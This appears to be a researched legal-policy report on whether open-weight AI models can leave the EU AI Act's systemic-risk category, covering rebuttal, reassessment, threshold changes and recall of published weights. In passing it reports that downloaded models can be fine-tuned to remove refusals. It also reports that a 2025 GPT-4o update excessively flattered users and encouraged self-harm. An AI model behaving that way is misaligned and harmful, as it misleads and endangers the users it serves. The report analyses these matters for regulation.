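# Can an open-weight AI model ever lose systemic-risk status?

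## Open weights, systemic-risk status and the argument that release is final

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since 1 August 2024. Part of it covers general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, which can carry out many different tasks and which other companies build into their own products. The Act classifies the most capable of these as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. This status brings extra duties for the provider, the person or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name.

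A model can also lose systemic-risk status, through procedures that the next section describes. But some providers publish their models for anyone to download and cannot take the copies back. One can therefore argue that a published model with this status must keep it permanently. This raises the questions of whether that argument holds and what the status achieves when the provider no longer controls the model.

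### What a provider gives up by publishing weights

A trained model consists of an architecture, which specifies the calculations, and weights, which are the learned numbers used in them. Anyone with both and enough computing power can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download.

Companies and journalists often call open-weight models "open source". *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide that the Beijing safety consultancy Concordia AI wrote with the Chinese developer Z.AI, distinguishes the two terms. Most frontier releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline, so outsiders can run and alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. The difference hardly matters to whether a release can be recalled, because the weights alone are enough to give other people a working model.

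Those people can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data to change its behaviour or skills. A hospital might fine-tune it on clinical notes, while a criminal might do so to make it answer requests its developer had trained it to refuse. Tse and colleagues add that fine-tuning on ordinary data can erode safety training by accident. They expect deliberate misuse of frontier models to come mainly from well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise.

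Other providers instead keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through a website or an API (an interface through which other software sends requests). If such a provider learns that a customer is using the model to write malware, it can read the requests, suspend the account, filter out similar requests from other customers, and replace the model with a corrected version overnight. As a last resort, it can switch the model off.

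Once a copy of the weights is on somebody else's hardware, the provider does not see the requests and has no account to suspend. It can publish a corrected version, but the fix works only where the people running the old one choose to install it. Filters on the provider's servers do not come with the weights either. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, acknowledged this in a risk policy of 3 December 2026. 刘 (2026) reported in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, for the business outlet Yicai, that the company therefore leaves its server guardrails off when it tests any model it plans to open.

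DeepSeek also sells access to its models over the web and through an API, and it keeps the ordinary controls over that use. By publishing the weights, a provider loses control over the copies, whose share of the model's total use varies from case to case.

### Systemic risk in the AI Act

Article 3(65) of the Act, in the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines systemic risk by three elements. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", from the model into the products others build on it. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping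 controls on tech giants* lists the dangers regulators have in mind: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

"High-impact capabilities" are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve.

A model can gain systemic-risk status in two ways, according to the European Commission's FAQ on the Act. The first depends on the model's own capabilities. The law uses training compute as a stand-in for capability because a provider can estimate it before training starts. Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), a hundred times the 10^23 FLOP that the Commission treats as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. The provider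 must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the presumption is wrong for its model. The threshold may change, since the Commission's overview page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes it as "currently under review".

The other way a model can gain systemic-risk status is through designation by the Commission, which can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Designation is for models that fall below the compute threshold but have capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

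Safeguards make no difference to either route. On the European Commission's reading, a well-protected model still presents systemic risk, if an acceptable one, and a provider that contests the status has to show that the risk would be absent even without the protections. This has a consequence for open weights that is easy to miss. When a stranger strips the refusals out of a downloaded model, the world may become more dangerous, but the model does not move any closer to the legal category, because the classification disregarded the refusals from the start. A modification bears on classification when it adds capability. (All this is the Commission's interpretation. Its guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.)

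Article 55 requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to evaluate it, including by adversarial testing. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

Systemic-risk status has a second disadvantage for open-weight providers, who can lose an exemption from some of the Act's ordinary paperwork. Providers of exempt open-source models need not keep technical documentation for the authorities, write documentation for companies that build on the model or, if they are based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. The European Commission lists the conditions for exemption in its Q&A on the guidelines. The licence must allow anyone to access, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the provider may not monetise it. The weights, the architecture and usage information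 must be public, and the model must not be a systemic-risk model. An open-weight model whose licence forbids certain uses is therefore not exempt in any case, while one with a fully free licence is exempt until it acquires systemic-risk status. Its provider then owes the ordinary documentation as well as the extra duties. With or without the exemption, the provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

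Losing systemic-risk status would therefore end the extra duties for providers of both open and closed models. For the provider of a genuinely open-source model, it would also restore the exemption.

### The models in question

Most leading Chinese models have publicly available weights, while several of the leading American ones do not, according to Hoje Macau's *Modelo da DeepSeek ultrapassou tentativas de desactivação* (2026). DeepSeek released its most advanced model, V4 Pro, in April 2026 and updated it in August. Z.AI, which makes the GLM models, is another frontier developer that releases open weights.

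V4 Pro is an example of this loss of control. Hoje Macau reported that Concordia AI, which DeepSeek commissioned to evaluate the model, found the August version substantially safer than the April one. Concordia also found that a malicious user with enough technical skill can get around the mechanisms behind the improvements. The August version replaces the April one on a hosted service, but anyone who downloaded the April weights still has them.

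Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The mean gap on its index of model capability is 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. That is close enough for regulators to care, but it leaves room for doubt about whether an open-weight model "matches or exceeds" the most advanced ones, as the definition of high-impact capabilities requires. Systemic-risk status therefore depends heavily on the compute presumption.

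Outsiders cannot tell from published figures whether DeepSeek's V4 Pro is a systemic-risk model. There appears to be no public estimate of training compute for it or for the other open-weight leaders of late 2026. Epoch AI lists models that it estimates to be above 10^25 FLOP, with a confidence grade for each, but some of the estimates are rough even for well-known systems. For Claude 3 Opus, a closed model, Epoch inferred 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP from benchmark scores and marked the figure as low-precision. DeepSeek can work out its own total and must notify the Commission if it is above that threshold.

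Article 52(6), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*, requires the Commission to ensure that a list of systemic-risk models is published and kept up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets and intellectual property. A search on 4 December 2026 found no such list, and no official notice that the Commission had designated a model or ended a designation. One legal-research website mentions a May 2026 decision naming three models, but the search found no official source confirming it. There therefore seems to be no public precedent for ending a designation, whether or not the model has open weights. Some models may still have systemic-risk status, because a model that qualifies by its own capabilities needs no Commission decision.

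Enforcement, however, has begun. The Commission's powers over providers of general-purpose models started on 2 August 2026, and its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set concerned safety, security and the monitoring of models already on the market. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) adds that Chinese companies were among the recipients, though the Commission has not named any of them and a request does not imply an infringement. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The April and August versions of V4 Pro may well count as one model for these purposes, since the Commission treats everything a provider derives from the same large pre-training run as the same model.

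### The argument in four steps

The case for permanent status runs as follows.

1. Copies cannot be recalled. Once people have downloaded the weights, the provider has no means of getting them back or disabling them.
2. Anyone who holds a copy can modify it, by removing safeguards or by adding skills that the original lacked.
3. So the risk does not fall. The copies persist, and later modifications can only keep the danger where it was or increase it.
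4. So the conditions for exit can never be met, since every way out requires somebody to show that the model no longer presents systemic risk.

The first two steps have published support. Tse and colleagues call open-weight releases "one-directional" because a company can open a closed model later, but nobody can withdraw weights once they are public. They also describe how one person can strip a model of its safeguards and pass the altered version on to many others. Steps 3 and 4 are a reconstruction of what someone has to add to get from these facts about copying to a permanent legal status, and most of the difficulty is in those two steps.

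Step 3 holds only if nothing outside the model changes in a way that lowers the risk. Tse and colleagues themselves estimate risk along four dimensions: the environment in which people use the model, the people who might misuse it, the capability the model gives them, and the resilience of society. Only the third is a property of the model, and they note that a change of environment can alter a model's risk profile while its capabilities stay the same. The European Commission similarly wrote in its questions and answers, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), that the set of systemic-risk models may change over time, with the state of the art and with society's adaptation to more advanced models.

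Step 4 follows only if the legal tests for losing systemic-risk status depend on the danger from copies already in circulation. If a test depends instead on how the model compares with the most advanced models of the day, a model might pass it while every copy remained as dangerous as before. Step 4 also contains the word "never", so one workable way to lose the status is enough to refute it.

The following sections test these steps in turn, beginning with the legal ways out, on which the last step depends.

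## The legal ways out of systemic-risk status

Contrary to step 4 of the argument for permanent status, the AI Act's procedures require something narrower than showing that the danger has gone. The procedure depends on how the model acquired the status. A provider whose model qualifies by its own capabilities can contest the classification when it notifies the Commission. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment later. The Commission can also change the compute threshold, which could release many models at once without a request from any provider.

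None of these routes leads to an intermediate status. Carey (2025) observes in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act grades AI systems in tiers but sorts general-purpose models into two groups, those with systemic risk and those without. A model that becomes somewhat less dangerous therefore keeps every extra duty until it leaves the systemic-risk group.

### Rebuttal with the notification

When a model crosses 10^25 FLOP, its provider can send the European Commission arguments against systemic-risk status with its notification. Under Article 52(2) of the AI Act, as published by the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, the arguments must show that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks because of "its specific characteristics". If they fall short, Article 52(3) requires the Commission to reject them, and the model keeps the status.

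Paragraphs 33 to 42 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover this procedure. A provider can argue either that its model lacks high-impact capabilities or that the model has them but presents no systemic risk.

A provider arguing that its model lacks these capabilities needs evidence such as actual or forecast benchmark scores, and the Commission strongly advises it to include details of the architecture, data and training methods. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission also considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold. A provider would presumably have a better chance with a model that used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and had mediocre scores than with one that used 5 × 10^25.

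The Commission confirms in paragraph 38 that the level that makes a model one of the "most advanced" can change, so an unchanged model can drop below that level as newer models overtake it. But a rebuttal is judged on the state of the field "at the time of notification" (paragraph 39), and a provider whose estimate already exceeds the threshold has to notify before the main training run begins. Many providers will therefore have to argue from forecasts, at a time when their new model is likely to compare best with its rivals.

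A provider will find it harder to concede the capabilities but deny the risk, because paragraph 40 rules out mitigations as grounds, whether in place or only planned. A closed provider's filters and account bans therefore don't help its case at this stage, and an open-weight provider isn't at a disadvantage for lacking them.

If the Commission accepts the arguments, the status ends, and the extra duties stop when the provider learns of the decision. Filing arguments does not suspend the duties in the meantime. If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it must first send the provider a draft decision and hear its reply.

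An acceptance is not final either. Under paragraph 42, the provider must notify again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if it learns that the information it gave was substantially wrong or incomplete. The Commission can then change the acceptance to a rejection, and it can also designate the model later on other grounds. This matters for open weights because, according to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, a model's full capabilities may become clearer once it is on the market. A provider might win its rebuttal based on forecasts, publish the weights, and then find that users get far more out of the model than it predicted. The model could then regain systemic-risk status after users had downloaded copies that the provider could not take back.

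These paragraph numbers refer to the text of 18 July 2025, which the Commission has promised to update as necessary. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, gives 18 July 2026 as the publication date of guidelines on general-purpose AI. The year is probably a mistake for 2025, and no revised version is known. If one exists, it could change the Commission's positions on mitigations and on the moving level.

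### Reassessment of a designation

Article 52(5) contains the Act's only express procedure for ending a systemic-risk status that the Commission has already conferred. It applies to models that the Commission designated under Article 52(4) on the criteria in Annex XIII. The provider must wait at least six months after designation and then send a reasoned request containing "objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation decision".

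The Commission must take the request into account and "may decide to reassess". A provider with good reasons therefore has a right to have them considered, but no clear right to a full reassessment. If the Commission reassesses and keeps the designation, the provider can ask again six months after that decision. The article sets no limit on the number of attempts.

It also sets no deadline for the Commission's answer and does not suspend the provider's duties while the request is pending. It sets no new waiting period if the Commission declines to reassess at all. The provider could perhaps file again at once, though doing so without something new to add would be unwise.

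In a reassessment, the Commission decides whether the model can "still" be considered to present systemic risks on the basis of the Annex XIII criteria. The word "still" implies that the answer can change, so the drafters evidently expected some designated models to stop qualifying. They made no exception for models whose weights are public.

### Models that qualify through their compute

A provider can request reassessment under Article 52(5) only if the Commission designated its model under Article 52(4). A model that acquired the status by crossing the compute threshold was not designated, so its provider cannot use Article 52(5). If a provider should have notified the Commission and did not, the Commission can designate the model under Article 52(1), but the provider cannot request reassessment of that designation either. Recital 111 refers more broadly to any provider "whose model has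 been designated", but it does so straight after describing designation on the Annex XIII criteria, and a recital cannot widen the article it explains.

Providers have unequal chances to contest systemic-risk status. If the Commission designated a model that fell below the threshold, the provider can request a reassessment every six months. The provider of a model that exceeded the threshold has only one express opportunity, at notification, even if the model is obsolete ten years later.

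Such a provider could argue from the wording of Article 51(1)(a), under which a model has the status if "it has high impact capabilities". The condition is in the present tense, and the level of capability it requires changes as the most advanced models do. A model that no longer matches them has therefore arguably stopped meeting the condition and lost its status without any decision. This argument is inferred from the text. The Commission writes in paragraph 27 that the status begins as soon as a model meets a condition, but does not explain what happens when the model stops meeting it.

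The presumption is an obstacle to that argument. A model's training compute never falls, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities for as long as the threshold stays at 10^25. Article 52 gives the provider no later opportunity to rebut the presumption. The provider could still ask the Commission to confirm that the status has ended, or it could stop complying, which risks a fine, and defend itself if the Commission opens a case.

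Changing the threshold would be a cleaner way out. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which shows the provision as of 27 July 2026, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act is a rule the Commission makes under a power given to it by the legislature. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, the presumption would no longer cover a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, whether or not its weights were public.

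Even then, the model would keep its systemic-risk status if it in fact had high-impact capabilities or if the Commission designated it. But its provider would no longer face a presumption against it. An earlier rejection of the provider's arguments might complicate this, because the Commission regards a rejection as confirming the status. Ideally, the delegated act would state what happens to earlier rejections.

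The Commission is reviewing the threshold and could raise it, lower it, or supplement it with benchmarks that track capability more directly. Article 51(3) mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons for changing it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold because they let developers reach a given capability with less compute, while growth in the compute used to train the leading models is a reason to raise it.

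### Whether the Commission can end a designation unasked

Reassessment under Article 52(5) begins with a request from the provider. A provider that has lost interest in an old model or gone out of business might never make one. Article 52 does not expressly empower the Commission to end a designation on its own initiative.

General EU administrative law probably fills the gap. An institution can normally repeal its own decision for the future, and the main limits on this power protect people who gained rights from the decision and relied on it. A designation imposes duties on the provider, so those limits should seldom apply. This reasoning applies general principles to a new provision, and no court appears to have ruled on the point.

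The Commission's own practice also suggests that it can remove a model's systemic-risk status without an express power to do so. Article 52 does not expressly allow the Commission to reverse an accepted rebuttal, but in paragraph 42 of the guidelines it claims the power to do so when the facts change. Reversing an acceptance takes away a benefit, which is ordinarily harder to justify than lifting a burden. If the Commission can take away that benefit without an express power, it can presumably also lift the burden of systemic-risk status. Article 52(6) also requires it to keep the list of systemic-risk models up to date, which suggests that it can remove models as well as add them.

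The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, supports an argument that the Commission cannot revoke a designation without a request. It amended the AI Act to let the AI Office reopen certain enforcement proceedings "upon request or on its own initiative" when the facts have changed materially. This power concerns commitments that companies offer in cases about AI systems, so it does not apply to the classification of models. But it shows that the legislature explicitly grants a power to act without a request when it wants to, and Article 52(5) has no such wording. On balance, the Commission probably can revoke a designation without a request, but a provider that wants its designation revoked would still do better to file one.

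### The Annex XIII criteria after publication

A reassessment is based on the criteria in Annex XIII, so a published model can pass only if something in that list can change in its favour. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* gives the full wording of the criteria summarised in the table. The Digital Omnibus's amendments skip from Article 50 to Article 56, leaving the articles on classification and reassessment unchanged.

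| Annex XIII criterion | Can it fall once the weights are public? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | No | The published files keep the same number. The provider can release a smaller version, but the large one stays in circulation. |
| (b) Quality or size of the data set | No | The training has already happened, and further training can only add data. |
| (c) Training compute, or substitutes such as cost, time and energy | No | The total is cumulative. It stays put or rises. |
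| (d) Input and output modalities, and the state-of-the-art thresholds for each | Only by comparison | The model handles the same kinds of input and output as before, but the thresholds can rise past it. |
| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations, including adaptability, autonomy, scalability and access to tools | By comparison, yes; in absolute terms, rarely | Users can raise the scores with better prompts and new tools. A score may come down if a test proves faulty. |
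| (f) Reach, which the Act presumes at 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Uncertain | Customers can leave the provider's service, but the presumption refers to past availability, and downloaders may never register. |
| (g) Number of registered end-users | Yes, on paper | The count can fall while use of downloaded copies grows. |

A provider cannot bring down a model's figures for the criteria in rows (a) to (c), but those figures do not by themselves make its status permanent, because the Act does not set a qualifying figure for any of them. Under the opening words of the Annex, the Commission takes the criteria into account to determine whether a model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those that give a model the status directly. Under Recital 111, this is to be "an overall assessment". The figures are evidence for a comparison with the most advanced models, so a parameter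 count that put a model among the leaders in one year may be unremarkable a few years later.

The inputs to these criteria are just as fixed for a closed model, since a company that keeps its weights on its own servers cannot reduce the compute it used to train them. If fixed inputs ruled out losing systemic-risk status, no designated model could ever lose it, and Article 52(5) would serve no purpose.

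Publishing a model's weights matters for row (e), which includes the model's "adaptability to learn new, distinct tasks" and the tools it can use. Once outsiders can fine-tune the model and connect it to any software, they may show that it is more adaptable than its provider claimed. The Commission could treat their results as evidence about the original model, even if someone else is responsible for the modified version. The provider of a closed model has more control over such evidence because it can decide which tools the model may use and who may fine-tune it.

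Rows (f) and (g) have a different problem, because they count registrations. People who download the weights from a public repository or get them from a colleague don't have to register with the provider. A provider could close its paid service, lose all its registered users, and cite the zero in its request while thousands of companies ran the model on their own machines. The Commission would be entitled to look beyond that figure, since the criterion is impact on the internal market and reaching 10,000 users only triggers a presumption.

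The text also leaves unclear what happens when a model loses users. The presumption applies when a model "has been made available to" at least 10,000 registered business users. On a literal reading, a model that once reached that number will always meet the condition, however many users leave. The condition could instead be read as a measure of current reach, which fits better with a procedure for assessing whether the model "still" presents systemic risks.

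It is also unclear whether reach alone can keep an outdated model in the category. Article 51(1)(b) allows designation for "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities, and recital 111 treats reach as an alternative to capability. Yet Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, and in paragraph 34 the Commission relies on that definition to conclude that a model without such capabilities presents no systemic risk. If an open-weight model stayed popular but fell well behind the most capable models, its provider would cite the definition to argue that it should lose the status, and the Commission could cite the recital to argue that it should not.

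### Whether publication is a bar to exit

Articles 51 and 52 and Annex XIII do not mention open weights, and they do not require a provider to recall or control copies of a model before it can leave the systemic-risk category. The best textual support for the view that publishing a model's weights prevents it from leaving is Recital 110, which lists "release and distribution strategies" and "the potential to remove guardrails" among the factors that influence systemic risk.

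Both phrases plainly describe open-weight models, and the recital adds that systemic risks can arise along a model's entire lifecycle. The Commission could use the recital to explain why an open-weight model worries it more than a similar closed one. But the recital lists these phrases among several general influences on risk, including reliability, fairness and autonomy, and doesn't make any of them a condition for losing systemic-risk status. Article 52(5) ties reassessment to Annex XIII, which contains neither phrase.

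The Commission's position on mitigations further weakens the case for keeping the status. Classification disregards guardrails, so evidence that users can remove them does not strengthen that case. Such evidence may matter a great deal for what the provider has to do under Article 55, which is a separate question from whether the model belongs in the category.

The legislature considered open release when it wrote these provisions. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* warns that, once an open-source model is released, measures to ensure compliance "may be more difficult to implement". It says providers should therefore notify before release, so that the AI Office can deal with them while they still control the model. The legislature did not respond to this difficulty by making the status permanent, and it left the provisions unchanged when it amended the Act in 2026.

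Publishing a model's weights could count for more in future assessments. Article 52(4) lets the Commission specify and update the Annex XIII criteria by delegated act, and recital 111 refers to thresholds that take account of how a provider will place its model on the market. The Commission might try to add the release method to the Annex, or propose a lower compute threshold for open weights. Neither change would necessarily make open release decisive. A rule that no published model could ever lose systemic-risk status would be hard to reconcile with Article 52(5), which the Commission cannot amend by delegated act.

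### An invented case: Model M

In a hypothetical case, a provider trains Model M with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, 60% of the threshold, and publishes the weights. No presumption applies, but the Commission finds M's capabilities equivalent to those of the most advanced models and designates it under Article 52(4) on 1 March 2027. The extra duties begin when the provider learns of the decision.

The provider can first request a reassessment on 1 September 2027. If it files that day and the Commission, after reassessing, decides on 1 December 2027 to keep the designation, the provider can file another request from 1 June 2028.

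The provider's most promising reason would be that newer models have overtaken M, supported by current benchmark results. This reason is new because the gap opened after 1 March 2027, and it is directly relevant to the comparison the Commission has to make. The gap may not be convincing after only six months, but the provider can wait to file until the evidence is better.

The provider could also submit research showing that the evaluations behind the designation overstated M's abilities, for example because the test questions had leaked into the training data. The Commission might object that the leak is not new because it happened before the designation. The provider would answer that the discovery is new and that nobody could have raised it earlier. If the designation rested on reach, the provider could cite a fall in registered business users, together with an honest estimate of how many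 businesses run downloaded copies. If the Commission had amended Annex XIII since the designation, the provider could argue that M does not meet the revised criteria.

Several other reasons would fail:

- M used less than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission knew this on 1 March 2027, and designation exists for models below the threshold.
- The provider has trained M to refuse more dangerous requests. Paragraph 40 concerns rebuttals, but its reasoning applies equally here: mitigation does not remove a model from the category.
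- The provider has taken the weights off its download page. Its own copy and everybody else's are as capable as before.
- The provider has carried out all its Article 55 duties. Annex XIII does not list good behaviour.
- The designation was wrong from the start. A provider that believes this should challenge the decision in court, because a reassessment request needs reasons that arose afterwards.

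Updating M carries a risk of its own. The Commission treats a provider's later training as part of the same model's lifecycle and, in paragraph 31 of the guidelines, tells providers to monitor their cumulative compute throughout it. If M's provider spent more than another 4 × 10^24 FLOP on improvements, the total would pass 10^25 and M would qualify through its compute as well. The provider would have to notify the Commission and could attach a rebuttal. If that failed, ending the designation would no longer be enough to free M, and Article 52(5) would offer no way to contest the other ground. (Recital 111 counts the compute that a provider uses "prior to deployment", so the provider might dispute whether training after release belongs in the total.)

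If M's provider does not train the model further, its compute stays at 6 × 10^24 FLOP and the provider can still file a request under Article 52(5). People who downloaded M can keep using and modifying their copies, and the provider does not have to recall those copies before filing.

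## Why a bank can shrink and released weights cannot be recalled

The argument for permanent status starts from a contrast between financial firms and published models. A financial firm is systemically important because its failure would hurt others. Its creditors would lose money, a hurried sale of its assets would lower the price of similar assets, and its borrowers might struggle to find another lender. These harms depend on what the firm owns, what it owes and to whom, so it can reduce the danger by selling assets and repaying short-term debt.

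GE Capital, the finance arm of the American industrial company General Electric (GE), shrank and was released from stricter federal supervision. The Financial Stability Oversight Council (2016), the US body that decides which non-bank financial firms need such supervision, imposed it in July 2013 and ended it in June 2016. By then the firm's total assets had fallen 52%, from $549 billion at the end of 2012 to $265 billion, and its short-term funding had fallen 86%, from $98 billion to $14 billion. The Council took these figures from GE's request for release.

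The fall in short-term funding mattered because this funding could have spread a failure at GE Capital to other companies. In 2012 GE Capital had $43 billion of commercial paper, short-term debt that it had to keep replacing with new borrowing. Money market funds, where investors keep cash they expect to be safe, held a significant amount of it. The Council feared that a default would cause losses at these funds, that their investors would rush to withdraw, and that other companies would then lose their short-term funding. By early 2016 GE Capital had $5 billion of commercial paper, and money market funds no longer held any.

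GE Capital disposed of about $272 billion of assets. Each loan it sold moved from its balance sheet to the buyer's. But when someone downloads a model, they get a full copy and the provider keeps its own.

One detail of the GE case does apply to models. The firm's holdings of corporate bonds and similar debt barely fell, from $24 billion to $23 billion, but they had become smaller relative to the markets for such securities, and the Council counted that in the firm's favour. A published model can likewise become less important without changing, as newer models overtake it.

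### Switching off a hosted model and deleting an open one

A provider that keeps the weights on its own servers can retire the model, which is close to shrinking. Its customers lose access the same day, and any fall in registered users reflects a real fall in use. Retirement is easier to undo than GE Capital's sales were, since the company still has the weights and could restart the service. But while the service is off, nobody outside the company can use the model unless they have a stolen copy.

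Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI releases in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it ran on its own servers. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Users didn't have to install anything or even know about the problem. OpenAI also published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million monthly downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote. OpenAI could not have reversed that release in the same way.

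The download figure shows the scale of distribution, but it doesn't measure how many copies exist. One company's servers may download the same files repeatedly, and a person who has downloaded the model once can copy it to a hundred machines without Hugging Face recording it.

Copies also take several forms. Some people upload exact duplicates, known as mirrors, to pages the provider doesn't control. Others compress the model by storing each weight with fewer bits, so that it fits on a smaller machine, or fine-tune it and share the result. If the provider deletes its official page, these copies remain. Exact duplicates would be the easiest to track down, because a compressed or fine-tuned file no longer matches the original.

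### Two removals and what happened to the copies

Runway created Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model that generates images from text, with funding from Stability AI, according to IEEE Spectrum. Sites such as Hugging Face and Civitai hosted the model, which became notorious because people used it to make sexual images of children. Stanford researcher David Thiel, who had investigated a public image dataset used to train such models, called for the withdrawal of the "tainted models" that could still produce this material.

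In late August 2024 Runway deleted the model from its Hugging Face page. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* quotes the company as calling this a "planned deprecation" of research models and code that it no longer actively maintained. By its own account, Runway was not attempting a recall, so the case shows what happens to a popular model when its publisher merely stops distributing it.

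People who already had the model experienced the deletion mainly as a software problem. On 30 August, a Hugging Face user, dn6, explained that one common way of loading the model still worked for anyone who had saved the files locally. It failed for everyone else because the software looked up its settings on the deleted page. They could fix this by pointing the software to another page with the same model.

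New users could also easily get around the problem. In a Hugging Face forum thread titled *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, aki0327 asked for help because the page was gone and they couldn't train the model further without downloading it. A reply gave the address of another page with the same content.

At least two other pages also offered the model. Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* is openly labelled as an archive of the model Runway took down. Its uploaders describe the main file as "hash-identical" to Runway's. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and in practice two files with the same hash are the same file. The uploaders also offer a converted version, whose name indicates that it uses 16-bit numbers. Another page, flishh's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, describes itself as a copy of the deleted Runway page and was still online in August 2026,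 two years after the deletion.

In the other removal, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, deleted models that generate the likenesses of real people, and users uploaded them again to Hugging Face and disguised the copies. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that they gave the copies bland names such as "Test model" so that a search for a celebrity's name would not find them. They also built a separate website where a visitor could enter a model's old name, its old Civitai address or its hash and get a link to a surviving copy.

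Both cases concern image models that had enthusiastic users and were small enough to store and share easily. An obscure model might well disappear if its publisher deleted it, and the loss would go unreported. But regulators are unlikely to worry much about models that nobody wants to keep. It is harder to tell whether a very large language model would survive as easily as Stable Diffusion did, which depends partly on hardware.

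### What a recall under Article 93 could mean

The AI Act lets the European Commission request that providers "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model" where this is necessary and appropriate, according to the Commission's *Article 93*, which shows the text as of 27 July 2026. Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that fails to comply. The recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* describes these measures as ways to enforce a provider's obligations, and it gives providers the procedural rights of general EU product law.

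None of this excludes models with published weights, but it is unclear what their providers would have to do. The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, which are the products built on models. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines recall as "any measure aiming to achieve" the system's return to the provider, its removal from service, or the disabling of its use. It defines withdrawal as any measure aiming to prevent a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. Article 93 does not adapt these definitions to models, though they are the obvious starting point.

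Both definitions refer to an aim. If the same approach applies to models, a provider could comply by seriously trying to get copies deleted, even if most of them survived. That would match ordinary product recalls, which seldom recover every unit. The table applies this reading to each measure.

| Measure | If the provider hosts the model | If the provider has published the weights |
|---|---|---|
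| Restriction | It limits who in the EU can use the service. | It blocks EU downloads from its own page. Other pages and existing copies remain. |
| Withdrawal | It stops offering the model to customers. | It deletes the official page and asks other sites to remove mirrors, but they may refuse. |
| Recall | It switches the model off, and all use of the service ends. | It publishes a warning and asks known users to delete their copies. It cannot check whether they do. |

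If the Commission requested a recall of Model M, the hypothetical model from the previous section, the provider could write to its registered business customers, ask Hugging Face to remove copies, and explain publicly why people should stop using the model. A hospital or a bank would probably comply, if only to protect itself, but a criminal group would ignore the request and the provider would never find out.

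The provider would also have little legal hold over people who kept their copies. If the licence is free enough for the open-source exemption, it allows people to run mirrors. Some common open-source licences, including the Apache 2.0 licence that OpenAI used for gpt-oss-120b, are expressly irrevocable. OpenAI could stop distributing the model, but it could not cancel the permission it had already given to people who comply with the licence.

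The Commission could not easily fill this gap by using Article 93 against the people who hold the copies. The article applies to providers, and someone who uploads a copy of another company's model has not developed it. The Act defines distributors as those who supply AI systems, which does not obviously include a site that only hosts a model's weights. A free mirror run by volunteers also does not clearly fall under "making available on the market", which requires a commercial activity. And if recall covers only what deployers hold, as it does for AI systems, it leaves out people who run the model at home for personal, non-professional use, because the Act does not treat them as deployers.

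Could the Commission insist on the result anyway, and fine a provider for every copy that survived? That seems unlikely. Article 93 allows only measures that are necessary and appropriate, and a demand that nobody can meet is hard to describe as appropriate. A provider could also invoke the general EU principle of proportionality, which requires a measure to be capable of achieving its purpose. The Commission would be on firmer ground if it specified actions within the provider's control, such as deleting the official page, contacting known customers and reporting which hosts had agreed to remove copies. (This is a reading of the text, since the Act does not say what recalling published weights involves.)

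More detailed rules exist for some of the Commission's other powers. An implementing regulation on general-purpose models entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The regulation's first article, published on EUR-Lex, lists model evaluations and proceedings that may lead to fines, but not requests for withdrawal or recall.

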